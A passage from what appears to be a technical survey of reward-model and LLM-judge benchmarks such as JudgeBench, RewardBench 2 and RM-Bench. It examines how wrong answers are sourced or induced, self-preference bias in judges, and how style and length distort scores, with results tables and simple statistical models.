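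The Skywork model was the best of five reward models and tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall. The comparison is not quite fair, because judges such as Claude saw each pair in both orders and lost the point if their verdicts conflicted. On coding, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%, the score expected from guessing.

These pairs were much harder than older ones. The same GPT-4o judge scored 91.0% on LLMBar Natural and 79.5% on MT-Bench. The best reward models reached 97% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, but only 64% on these. Drawing both answers from one model can't fully explain the difference, because the questions are also harder. Tan and colleagues also suspect that many reward models had trained on the source data for RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

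With only 350 pairs, small differences between models mean little. Enlarging the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770 left the order of six judges unchanged, but lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.2 points and raised Claude 3 Haiku's by 4.3.

### A disadvantage for the model that wrote the answers

Using one author removes the effect of a judge's or reward model's taste for particular authors. Suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of a term for the quality of the answer, $q$, and a constant lean towards its author, $b$:

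$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_{\text{author}(y)}$$

When the same model wrote both answers, the reward model's lean toward that model's answers, $b$, cancels out of the difference between the scores. Malik and colleagues found such leans when they had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models built on the same base model ranked that model's answers somewhat higher than the other groups did.

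But the method introduces its own bias, because the benchmark consists of questions that one model sometimes answers incorrectly. To measure this bias, Tan and colleagues repeated the procedure using answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got 270 pairs.

| Judge | Accuracy on GPT-4o's pairs | Accuracy on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 44.8 | −19.5 |
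| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 53.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3 | 45.2 | −7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 36.7 | −4.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1 | 32.2 | −0.9 |

The three judges that wrote neither set scored 4.1 points lower on Claude's pairs on average, so those pairs seem to be somewhat harder for judges in general. Claude's own score fell about 15 points more than that average. The second set has a larger share of knowledge pairs, but reweighting Claude's scores on the first set to match explains only half a point of its drop.

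The results for GPT-4o are much weaker evidence of a penalty. If judging its own answers had lowered GPT-4o's score as much as it lowered Claude's, GPT-4o should have scored much higher on Claude's pairs than on its own. Instead it scored 2.7 points lower, a drop only 1.4 points smaller than that of the three judges that had written neither set. The penalty evidently varies a lot between models, and five judges are too few to show why.

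The penalty is large enough to change which model scores higher. Claude leads GPT-4o by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs but trails it by 9.1 points on Claude's pairs. A developer choosing between the two as a judge would reach opposite conclusions depending on which set they used.

Tan and colleagues argue that the bias affects only the model that generated the answers. Later work makes this doubtful. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve nine sets of problems and mark solutions as correct or incorrect. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept a wrong solution from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept one from another family.

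Lu and colleagues measure a checker's value as the share of the solutions it accepts that are correct, minus the share of all solutions that are correct. Suppose half of all solutions are correct and a checker accepts 90% of the correct ones. If it also accepts 60% of the wrong ones, 60% of the solutions it accepts are correct, a gain of 10 percentage points. If it accepts only 30% of the wrong ones, 75% of the solutions it accepts are correct, a gain of 25 points. Across the models, gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when it checked those of a model from another family. Gains shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike.

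The problem may be worst for reasoning models. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that a second check adds little when a model has already checked its work. If so, the mistakes left in its answers are ones the first check missed.

JudgeBench may therefore also be unfair to models related to GPT-4o, such as GPT-4o-mini. The effect may differ in size, because Lu and colleagues' checkers marked one solution at a time, and a judge that would accept either of two answers alone may still prefer the right one when it compares them. A careful designer would still draw pairs from several model families and report each judge's score with and without the pairs from its own family.

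### Judging compared with solving

Checking an answer should be easier than finding one, especially when there are only two candidates. To test this, Tan and colleagues had four models solve JudgeBench's questions themselves.

| Model | Overall: solving | Overall: judging | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
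| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

(The published table lists Llama's 67.9% under reasoning and 63.3% under mathematics. Those two figures must be in the wrong columns, since 67.9% is 38 of the 56 mathematics questions and no whole number out of 98 reasoning questions gives it.)

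Overall, the two abilities are close. For GPT-4o, this partly results from how the questions were selected, since the procedure keeps only those that GPT-4o sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, but the other three models had no part in the selection.

All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it but judged code worse than they wrote it. Tan and colleagues conclude that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot and that code is harder to evaluate. This fits the tasks, because a judge of mathematics has only two proposed results to choose between, whereas a judge of code has to trace two unfamiliar programs through inputs that may not appear in either answer.

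The coding result is based on only 42 problems, so GPT-4o's 14-point gap is a difference of six problems. Requiring consistent verdicts also lowers the judges' scores but not the solvers'. The difficulty does not seem to be permanent, since o3-mini at its high setting judged every coding pair correctly.

In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked at individual problems from PPE instead of averages. They too found that better solvers were better judges. When they put the correct answer in the prompt, accuracy rose to about 95% for every model, so not knowing the answer was the main obstacle. Yet the models misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they had solved correctly. Luck probably explains some of this gap, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right once without doing so reliably.

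Sun and colleagues say the gap arises because models solve problems less well when asked to judge answers. They trained a small Qwen model to write its own solution before giving a verdict, and rewarded it separately for a correct solution and a correct verdict. Its accuracy on PPE's correctness data rose from 56.7% to 65.5%. Changing only the prompt also helped GPT-4o on JudgeBench, where it scored 50.9% when asked only for a verdict and 56.6% when asked to write its own answer first.

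JudgeBench largely measures whether a judge can solve the problem itself, because a judge can work out the answer and pick the candidate that matches it without finding the mistake in the other. This still tests correctness, and style is little help. But it's weaker evidence about how the judge would handle a history essay or medical advice, where there is no final answer to match.

### One author for all four answers

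Malik and colleagues drew right and wrong answers from the same model for a different reason in one domain of RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following. Each of its 160 items is a user's question with an added constraint, such as a ban on the letter "u". A program checks whether each answer meets the constraint, and the team combined one that does with three that don't.

Malik and colleagues took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, so that their general quality would be similar and the right answer would depend on the constraint. If a weak model wrote the compliant answer and a strong model wrote the others, the item would have no clear label, because a reader could reasonably prefer an excellent answer with one stray "u" to a poor answer without any. The researchers used five strong models across the domain, which keeps the benchmark from depending on one model's weaknesses.

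The team removed constraints that made no sense for a prompt, such as a rule about variable names in a question unrelated to code. They also removed the strictest ones, including a rule that each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, because following them made the answer worse.

This domain was the hardest for almost every leading model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 55.3%, and no conventional reward model in the top group exceeded 45.0%, while guessing would score 25%. But some of the difficulty comes from the labels. The same model wrote the answers, so they are similar in quality on average, but avoiding a common letter may still make an answer worse. Land and Bikel describe cases where the chosen answer satisfies a surface constraint but a rejected answer better serves the purpose of the prompt. Such cases may help explain why this domain had the highest share of flagged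 items in RewardBench 2.

### When the answers come from different models

The best evidence against requiring right and wrong answers to come from the same model is from RewardBench 2's Factuality domain. Malik and colleagues built some trial versions in which all four answers to a prompt came from the same model, and others in which they drew accurate and inaccurate answers at random from a pool of nine models. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. They chose the mixed version, mainly for consistency with their other domains.

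The mixed Factuality items are labeled by accuracy, and any model in the pool can supply either a right or a wrong answer. This differs from RewardBench's AlpacaEval pairs, where the label depends on which model wrote the answer. Using mixed items therefore doesn't contradict the case against strong-versus-weak pairs, though it may seem to.

Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of answers from a strong model that is accurate 80% of the time and a weaker one that is accurate 50% of the time. If a designer draws one accurate and one inaccurate answer at random, the strong model wrote the accurate one and the weaker model the inaccurate one in 44% of pairs. The reverse is true in 11%, and the same model wrote both answers in the remaining 45%. A reward model that only favours the strong model's style would score about 66% on these pairs, compared with 100% if the designer had labelled pairs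 by author.

Most of the harm in the old method therefore comes from labelling by author. Mixing authors does much less harm, and that harm shrinks as the models in the pool become more alike in accuracy and style.

The Factuality result covers only factual questions, so it can't show that the same holds for mathematics or code. A high correlation across many reward models can also hide a large change for one of them. In the test with Claude's pairs, four of the five judges kept the same order among themselves, and only Claude, which wrote the pairs, changed position relative to them.

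Mixing authors is also practical, because single-author items are hard to collect from good models. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly 90% of the time. Five attempts will produce the right and wrong answers needed for a pair 41% of the time. An item with one right and three wrong answers needs at least three failures in five attempts, which happens less than 1% of the time. Pairs are also getting harder to collect. Of the same 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to 347, while the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for only 233. As models improve, designers have to find harder questions, use weaker authors, or ask a model to make mistakes on purpose.

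## Producing wrong answers on purpose

Sampling yields wrong answers only where a strong model fails fairly often and there is a way to detect the failures. Telling the model to make a mistake can produce a wrong answer in one attempt, even in open-ended chat, where no answer key exists. This mistake is an induced error, whereas a natural error is one a model makes while trying to answer correctly. The errors a reward model encounters in use are mostly natural, so induced errors make a good test only if spotting them takes the same skill.

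### Inserting a factual error

For RM-Bench's chat pairs, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o one of its own correct answers and told it to insert a single error. The prompt contained 23 worked examples, most with an original sentence, a description of the error, the corrupted sentence and the key words that carry the error. One example changes the number of cruciate ligaments in the knee from two to three by adding a "middle cruciate ligament".

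Some of the examples are obvious. One credits the theory of relativity to Isaac Newton, and another lists Ubuntu, an operating system, among web browsers. A third puts the city of Changchun in the wrong province and changes its winter sports to "spring sports".

Even with these examples, about three-quarters of the prompts failed the human check. (The paper's text puts the survivors at 183, but its table of statistics gives 129, as does *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses RM-Bench to study bias in reward models.)

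Inserting errors also seems to have made the wrong chat answers longer. In RM-Bench's chat pairs, the detailed plain-text answers average 351 tokens when right and 406 when wrong, so the wrong answers are 16% longer. In its mathematics pairs, where the errors are natural, the averages are 500 and 504. The extra length in chat lowers the score of a reward model that favours long answers and raises the score of one that favours short answers, whether or not either detects the error.

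For the Factuality domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues gave models a standing instruction to make subtle factual errors while answering, rather than editing errors into finished answers. A model can then build the whole answer around its mistake, but the right and wrong answers also differ in many other ways. In an item about Test and one-day cricket, one rejected answer includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Another gives the minimum number of innings per team in a Test as four, when the maximum is two. The first mistake reads like a joke, but a model might well make the second without being told to make errors.

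### Answering a slightly different question

A designer can also get a wrong answer without asking the model for one, by giving it a different prompt. The answer is fluent and often true, but it doesn't follow the original prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used this method for much of LLMBar, the source of most of RewardBench's Chat-Hard section.

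For the largest adversarial subset, Neighbor, they searched a dataset for the instruction most similar to the original, subject to a limit:

$$I' = \underset{I'':\ \text{sim}(I,I'')<\epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \text{sim}(I,I'')$$

Here $I$ is the original instruction, $I'$ is the selected one, and $\text{sim}$ is the similarity between numerical representations of their meaning. The upper limit $\epsilon$ excludes instructions so similar that one answer would work for both. The preferred answer was a weak model's response to $I$, usually from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The rejected answer was the dataset's own answer to $I'$, which came from a stronger model or a person.

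One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4, and its neighbour asks how to calculate a cube's surface area in general. The chosen answer is "96", which the team corrected by hand from LLaMA's original answer of 144. The rejected answer explains the calculation in two sentences and ends with the formula $6s^2$, but doesn't give the number.

For another subset, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction. In one case, it changed a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" into one about "bigger fish to fry", and ChatGPT's good explanation of the familiar idiom became the wrong answer to the original question. GPT-4 usually replaced a phrase with a related one, so its alterations were less varied than the neighbours from the dataset.

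Zeng and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4 directly for an answer that looked good but was unhelpful. It usually gave either a correct answer or an obviously bad one. For example, when asked why 4/16 equals 1/4, it wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. Few of the resulting pairs were included in the benchmark.

The team then filtered all these candidates. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared each pair in both orders, and the team discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts favoured the intended answer. Team members read and corrected the remaining pairs. With its simplest prompt, a GPT-4 judge scored 93.5% on LLMBar's natural pairs, 73.1% on the adversarial ones and 64.2% on the neighbours. Telling it to put instruction-following first raised the adversarial score to 80.8%. Judges based on ChatGPT scored below chance on the adversarial set, but the filter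 had kept the pairs that ChatGPT tended to get wrong, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would do on unfiltered pairs.

Neighbor pairs also reverse the style cue found in strong-versus-weak pairs, because the stronger writer supplies the wrong answer. In the formula $A = d + (1-d)\,s$, this lowers $s$, the chance that style points to the chosen answer. If $s$ is 0.05, a model that detects 30% of the mistakes scores 33.5% and one that detects 60% scores 62%. The gap is 28.5 points, compared with 1.5 points when $s$ is 0.95. Such pairs expose a reward model that favors polish, such as Starling-RM-34B, which scored 31%. But a model that had learned to penalize polish would do well on them without understanding the instruction.

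Malik and colleagues adapted the method for Focus, the largest domain of RewardBench 2, with 495 items. A language model slightly rewrites a user's prompt, and answers to the rewritten versions become the three rejected answers. One user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected answers instead discuss its effects on post-war international relations, its environmental impact and the shift in American public opinion. Checking their facts would not identify the right answer, because the item tests relevance. The team checked the method instead of every item, so some rewrites may have changed too little to make the answers wrong.

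Judging relevance and judging factual accuracy are quite separate skills. In a later version of the team's results, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scored 97.6% on Focus but only 68.8% on Factuality, while Claude Opus 4, used as a judge, scored 86.2% and 82.7%. Training data strongly affects both scores. When the team trained reward models from the same base model on two different preference datasets, the best one trained on the Skywork data scored 22 points higher on Focus than the best one trained on the Tülu data, but 11 points lower on Factuality.

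### Refusing and complying

In safety pairs, the wrong answer refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. RM-Bench has 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about bombing an enemy base in the video game *Battlefield 3*. The chosen answer gives game tactics. The rejected answer, which GPT-4o wrote when instructed to be overly cautious, declines and suggests focusing on teamwork. Another 284 prompts are harmful, so the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies.

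Refusals are easy to recognise, especially since the instruction for writing over-cautious responses told GPT-4o to open with a stock apology. But as in RewardBench, refusing is right in one subset and wrong in the other, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

RewardBench 2 seems to lack this protection. Malik and colleagues describe each of its 450 Safety items as having one answer that declines the request and three that comply. One example is a request for instructions for building a homemade tattoo gun. If every item follows that pattern, a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100%. All the leading models in the later results scored above 88% on Safety, but those scores can't show how many of them would also reject a needless refusal.

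### Editing answers based on documents

When an answer has to rely on a supplied document, a benchmark can check the answer against that document. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) used this in *Does Context Matter?* to build ContextualJudgeBench, which has 2,000 pairs of answers in eight roughly equal splits. The judge should first consider whether an answer rightly refuses or responds, then whether the document supports its claims, then whether it is complete, and finally whether it is concise. Each split tests one of these criteria, using pairs of answers that are meant to be equal on the earlier ones.

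Some pairs use people's existing ratings of natural answers. For others, a language model wrote a faulty answer from scratch or edited a good one. To make an answer less complete, for instance, the model dropped the lines that relied on certain citations and expanded on others, which kept the length similar. To make one less concise, it inserted quotations from the document.

The table gives the results for OpenAI's o1, the best judge in the 2025 paper. A judge had to choose the correct answer with the two answers shown in each order, so guessing would score 25%.

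| Split | Source of the wrong answers | Average tokens, chosen and rejected | o1's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable questions | Model-written refusals | 108, 95 | 96.0 |
| Refusal, unanswerable questions | Model-written false answers | 64, 63 | 48.4 |
| Faithfulness, questions | Human ratings and model-written errors | 99, 101 | 84.4 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | Human ratings | 97, 91 | 59.2 |
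| Completeness, questions | Human ratings and model edits | 98, 113 | 48.4 |
| Completeness, summaries | Human ratings | 93, 89 | 63.7 |
| Conciseness, questions | Human ratings and model edits | 116, 281 | 15.3 |
| Conciseness, summaries | Human ratings | 77, 118 | 27.0 |

For faithfulness, the split with induced errors was much easier than the one without. GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 all showed this pattern, with gaps of 17 to 22 points. The documents behind the summaries are also about four times as long, which may explain part of the gap. For completeness and conciseness, the splits with model edits were harder. Those edits left the wrong answer longer than the right one, and judges tend to choose longer answers. An induced error can therefore be unusually easy or unusually hard to detect, depending on whether the side effects of producing it make judges less or more likely to choose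 the wrong answer.

Judges sometimes reached the correct verdict without finding the fault. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and counted a verdict as correct only if it was based on the right criterion. This lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average.

### Natural errors are harder to spot

Malik and colleagues made the most direct comparison while developing the Factuality domain. Of the versions they tried, reward models did worst on the one whose rejected answers contained only natural errors. This suggests that when a model is told to make mistakes, its answers contain recognizable signs, such as an odd invented detail or a claim that doesn't fit its context, and that reward models respond to them.

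Another possible explanation is that natural and induced errors tend to involve different facts. Natural errors occur only where a model failed, which is more likely with obscure facts, whereas a model can make mistakes on request about facts that every reward model judges correctly. To separate the two effects, a designer would need natural and induced errors in answers to the same prompts, ideally about the same facts.

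The paper reports that the finished domain has 213 natural and 269 prompted completions. These figures probably count items rather than individual completions, since each of the domain's 475 items has four answers, though the two figures add up to 482. Keeping only the natural items would have left less than half the domain and, for a reward model with a true accuracy of 70%, raised the standard error from 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points.

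Adding induced errors makes the sample larger, but the overall score then combines the ability to catch natural errors with the ability to catch induced ones. Suppose one reward model gets 70% of both kinds right, while another gets 60% of the natural errors and 80% of the induced ones. The second scores 71.2% overall and ranks higher, though it is worse at catching natural errors, the kind that occur in best-of-n selection. Publishing the two scores separately would solve this with no drawback.

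*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on AI-written notes of medical consultations, pairing a clean note with a copy containing one error. One judge scored 0.939 on errors made for the benchmark by adding or altering content, but 0.827 on errors curated by physicians (chance is 0.5). This supports the pattern that manufactured errors are easier to catch than natural ones, but doesn't prove it, because curated errors aren't necessarily natural.

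Their larger finding is that judges' scores depend on which kind of error designers induce. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the error was a missing fact. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. A benchmark built only by inserting false statements would therefore miss the most common kind of error and make the judges look much better than they are.

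Omissions are also harder to produce. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place, so deleting a sentence often didn't remove the fact. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, only 71 passed a check that the fact was gone and the note still read naturally.

Imitated mistakes can also be too uniform. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had judges grade 224 real exam answers from high-school students and 224 answers that models wrote in the role of students. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark exactly on 67.6% of the model-written answers but only 37.7% of the real ones. All four judges did worse on the real answers, and rewriting the answers in a different style didn't close the gap. The students' errors were more varied than the models' errors, which fell into a few predictable patterns. Reward models mostly score text from other models,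 so this doesn't show that they would struggle equally with errors that models make unintentionally.

Reading individual items may not reveal such uniformity. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 164 of 196 model-written student programs for human work and rated the errors in them as more plausible than those of real students. But two kinds of mistake, those in conditions and those in boundary cases, made up 68% of the models' errors.

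### Making induced errors harder to recognise

One remedy is to introduce errors with a program instead of a language model, which keeps the wording the same. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes tests of judges based on 720 mathematics solutions with correct answers. A program changes one number between 40% and 70% of the way through a solution, where a judge can't find it by looking only at the first or last step. The new number is a near miss, such as the old one shifted by one or with two digits swapped. A natural error usually carries through to the result, but here the later steps still follow from the original number, so a judge can catch the edit by noticing that two adjacent lines are inconsistent.

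Program-made edits are also easier to verify. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a dataset in which a length limit cut one model's false answers to a few words. The fault created one apparent bias in the judges and distorted the measurement of another. No automatic check of the dataset could reveal the fault, because a model-written false answer has no correct form to compare it with. When Ballı introduced a similar fault into a small dataset of program-made edits, comparing each wrong answer with its original caught every case.

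Formal mathematics has the same advantage, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof fails. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) includes proofs with two facts in the wrong order, and broken proofs with reassuring comments that explain each step. The comments make the error harder to recognise, but the label is just as certain because they don't affect the proof checker.

In most subjects, a model has to write the error. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) assigns the model a specific type of failure, requires the result to look like natural output, and then has the model grade its own rewrite against a checklist. The checklist helps to show what the rewrite got wrong, but someone other than the model needs to check whether it looks natural. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters read 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into research papers. They found only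 8% obviously AI-written, but judged that 34% didn't fit the neighbouring sentences.

Some changes inserted as errors aren't errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which also inserts errors into papers, checked 40 insertions by hand and found that 33 were valid errors, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. Land and Bikel list error insertion among the mechanical rules that produce wrong labels.

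A model may also recognise its own writing, and Zeng and colleagues warned that this might give GPT-4 judges an unfair advantage on the bad answers GPT-4 had written. In the one test of this on radiology reports, *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 inserted the errors and showed no particular advantage in finding them. As with the medical notes, judges found most of the false findings but undercounted the missing ones.

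*Beyond Imitation* argues that awkwardly inserted errors should make a benchmark easier, so systems that still miss them have a real weakness. This reasoning holds for low scores if the labels are right and the insertion hasn't made the wrong answer more attractive. It doesn't show that high-scoring systems can detect errors, since they may be noticing the awkwardness instead.

Copying the content of natural errors may not be enough either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach models self-correction by training them on inserted arithmetic mistakes. The inserted mistakes covered nearly all the ones the models made naturally, often down to the exact tokens, yet the models didn't learn to correct their own. This training experiment is only indirect evidence about benchmarks, but it suggests that natural and inserted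 errors differ in more than their content.

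## Separating correctness from length and formatting

A wrong answer usually differs from the right one in length or layout as well as in correctness, however the benchmark designer obtains it. In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues vary this difference on purpose rather than trying to remove it, so that style favours the right answer in some comparisons and the wrong answer in others. They then measure how much a reward model's accuracy changes.

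### Three styles and nine comparisons

GPT-4o wrote most of RM-Bench's answers, and it tends to write long ones with Markdown, the markup used for headings, lists and bold text. Liu and colleagues keep these answers as the most elaborate of three versions. They then prompt GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without changing the content, which gives a detailed plain-text version, and to summarise that version into a concise one.

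Each prompt then has three right answers and three wrong ones. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three levels:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed plain text | Rejected: detailed Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed plain text** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

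Number the styles 1 to 3 from plainest to most elaborate, and let $A_{st}$ be the pairwise accuracy when the chosen answer has style $s$ and the rejected one style $t$. The three accuracies are then

$$\text{Easy} = \frac{A_{21}+A_{31}+A_{32}}{3}, \qquad \text{Normal} = \frac{A_{11}+A_{22}+A_{33}}{3}, \qquad \text{Hard} = \frac{A_{12}+A_{13}+A_{23}}{3}$$

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on Easy, Normal and Hard, while one that always picked the more elaborate answer would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. The gap between Easy and Hard therefore measures the effect of style, and Normal accuracy comes closest to measuring correctness alone.

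Every prompt contributes to all three levels, and only the styles of the two answers change between them, so the Hard comparisons contain the same errors as the Easy ones. The name "Hard" can be misread to mean that the errors are subtler. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), for example, cites a low Hard score as evidence that a reward model misses "subtle, distributed errors".

The misreading affects how to interpret Miao and colleagues' own results. Their method, which changes how a reward model combines information from different parts of an answer, raised a small Phi-3.5 model's overall RM-Bench score from 58.0% to 59.8%. Normal accuracy rose from 60.2% to 66.0%, so the model got better at recognising errors. But Easy accuracy rose from 79.1% to 92.2% while Hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%, so it also became much more dependent on style.

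### The launch results

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 63.8 |

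(The published chat scores correspond to whole numbers out of 549 comparisons, three for each prompt, so the launch results seem to use 183 chat prompts, the larger of the paper's two figures.)

The Skywork model had the best average, but its accuracy dropped by 42 points between Easy and Hard, to 46.6%. Liu and colleagues point out that this is below the 50% expected from guessing. The model often chose the correct answer when the styles matched, so it wasn't guessing. It often chose the wrong answer when that answer was more elaborate.

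SOLAR shows the opposite pattern. Its accuracy rose as the right answer became plainer relative to the wrong one, so on the whole it favoured plain answers. The effect was strongest on harmful requests, where it preferred the refusal in 95.7% of comparisons when the refusal was the plainer answer, but in only 46.7% when it was the more elaborate one. In code it favoured elaborate answers, scoring 56.0% on Easy and 42.5% on Hard.

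SOLAR also had the highest Hard accuracy among the 20 models with the best averages, although its Normal accuracy was 7 points below Skywork's. A high Hard score can come from a bias towards plain text as well as from good judgement, so it means little without the other two scores.

Training data had a large effect on style bias. Four of the reward models started from the same 13-billion-parameter language model, and each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different preference dataset:

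| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2 | 61.4 | 49.7 |
| Nectar | 61.5 | 55.5 | 45.4 |
| StackExchange | 86.7 | 60.3 | 23.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 |

The model trained on Chatbot Arena votes did barely better than chance when the two answers matched in style. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, the model picked it about five times out of six. This suggests that votes may mix correctness with style, but the evidence comes from only one model.

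The training method mattered too. DPO models trained on the same four datasets averaged 2 to 5 points higher than these reward models. The DPO model trained on HH-RLHF favoured plain answers, scoring 53.6% on Easy and 69.6% on Hard, while the ordinary reward model trained on the same data favoured elaborate ones.

Some developers have tried to avoid style bias by having a reward model give separate scores for correctness and verbosity. Liu and colleagues tested whether one such model, Nemotron-340B-Reward, gave right answers higher correctness scores regardless of length. It clearly did so only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so having a separate correctness score didn't ensure that the model could detect errors.

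### Estimating the style bonus

The three accuracies give a rough estimate of how much style affects a reward model's scores compared with correctness. The calculation below is an illustration that relies on simplifying assumptions, not a result from the paper.

Suppose that when the styles match, the right answer's lead over the wrong one varies across prompts according to a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. Call $\mu$ the correctness margin. Suppose also that the more elaborate answer always gets a fixed bonus $b$. The right answer wins whenever its total lead is above zero, so

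$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(\mu + b), \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(\mu), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(\mu - b)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Reversing $\Phi$ for Skywork's three scores gives

$$\mu + b \approx 1.227, \qquad \mu \approx 0.665, \qquad \mu - b \approx -0.085$$

The Easy score implies a style bonus of 0.56 and the Hard score implies one of 0.75. Their average is 0.66, close to the correctness margin of 0.67. On these assumptions, the best model rewarded a more elaborate style about as much as it rewarded correctness.

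With no bonus for style, all three accuracies would equal the Normal accuracy of 74.7%. Hard would rise by 28 points and Easy would fall by 14, but the average would rise by less than 5, from 70.1% to 74.7%. Most of the effect of style cancels out in the average, so readers can learn little about that effect from a leaderboard sorted by average accuracy.

There are also large differences between domains that the overall figures don't show. This table repeats the calculation for each domain, with the bonus defined as half the distance between the Easy and Hard values. The units are each domain's own standard deviation, so the last two columns can be compared within a row but not between rows.

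| Skywork model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness margin | Style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Safety | 97.7 | 96.1 | 93.4 | 1.77 | 0.24 |

In chat, mathematics and code, the style bonus was larger than the correctness margin, and the model got only about a third of the Hard comparisons right. In safety, where the two answers differ obviously, style hardly mattered. The overall Hard accuracy of 46.6% averages these two cases, so it isn't representative of either.

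By the same calculation, the correctness margin of Miao and colleagues' Phi-3.5 model rose from 0.26 to 0.41, but its style bonus rose more, from 0.60 to 1.11.

A single fixed bonus is too simple. For SOLAR, the Easy score implies a bonus of −0.27, but the Hard score implies −0.05. The true bonus must vary between prompts, and making concise text detailed may matter more or less than adding Markdown. The estimate also assumes that rewriting an answer changes only its style.

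### What the rewriting changes

The average token lengths of the rewritten answers show that this assumption doesn't fully hold. Each cell gives the average for the chosen answers first, then for the rejected ones.

| Domain | Concise | Detailed plain text | Detailed Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40, 40 | 351, 406 | 423, 489 |
| Safety | 25, 29 | 172, 183 | 385, 438 |
| Mathematics | 319, 321 | 500, 504 | 720, 720 |
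| Code | 503, 488 | 628, 623 | 664, 658 |

The difference in length between concise and detailed answers varies widely by domain. In chat, a detailed plain-text answer is about nine times as long as a concise one, but in code it is only about 25% longer. A smaller gap between Easy and Hard in code may therefore reflect a smaller change in style as well as a weaker bias.

Removing Markdown also shortened the answers more than it should have. The chosen safety answers shrank from 385 tokens to 172, which is too much to come from deleting asterisks and heading marks alone, so GPT-4o must have cut content as well.

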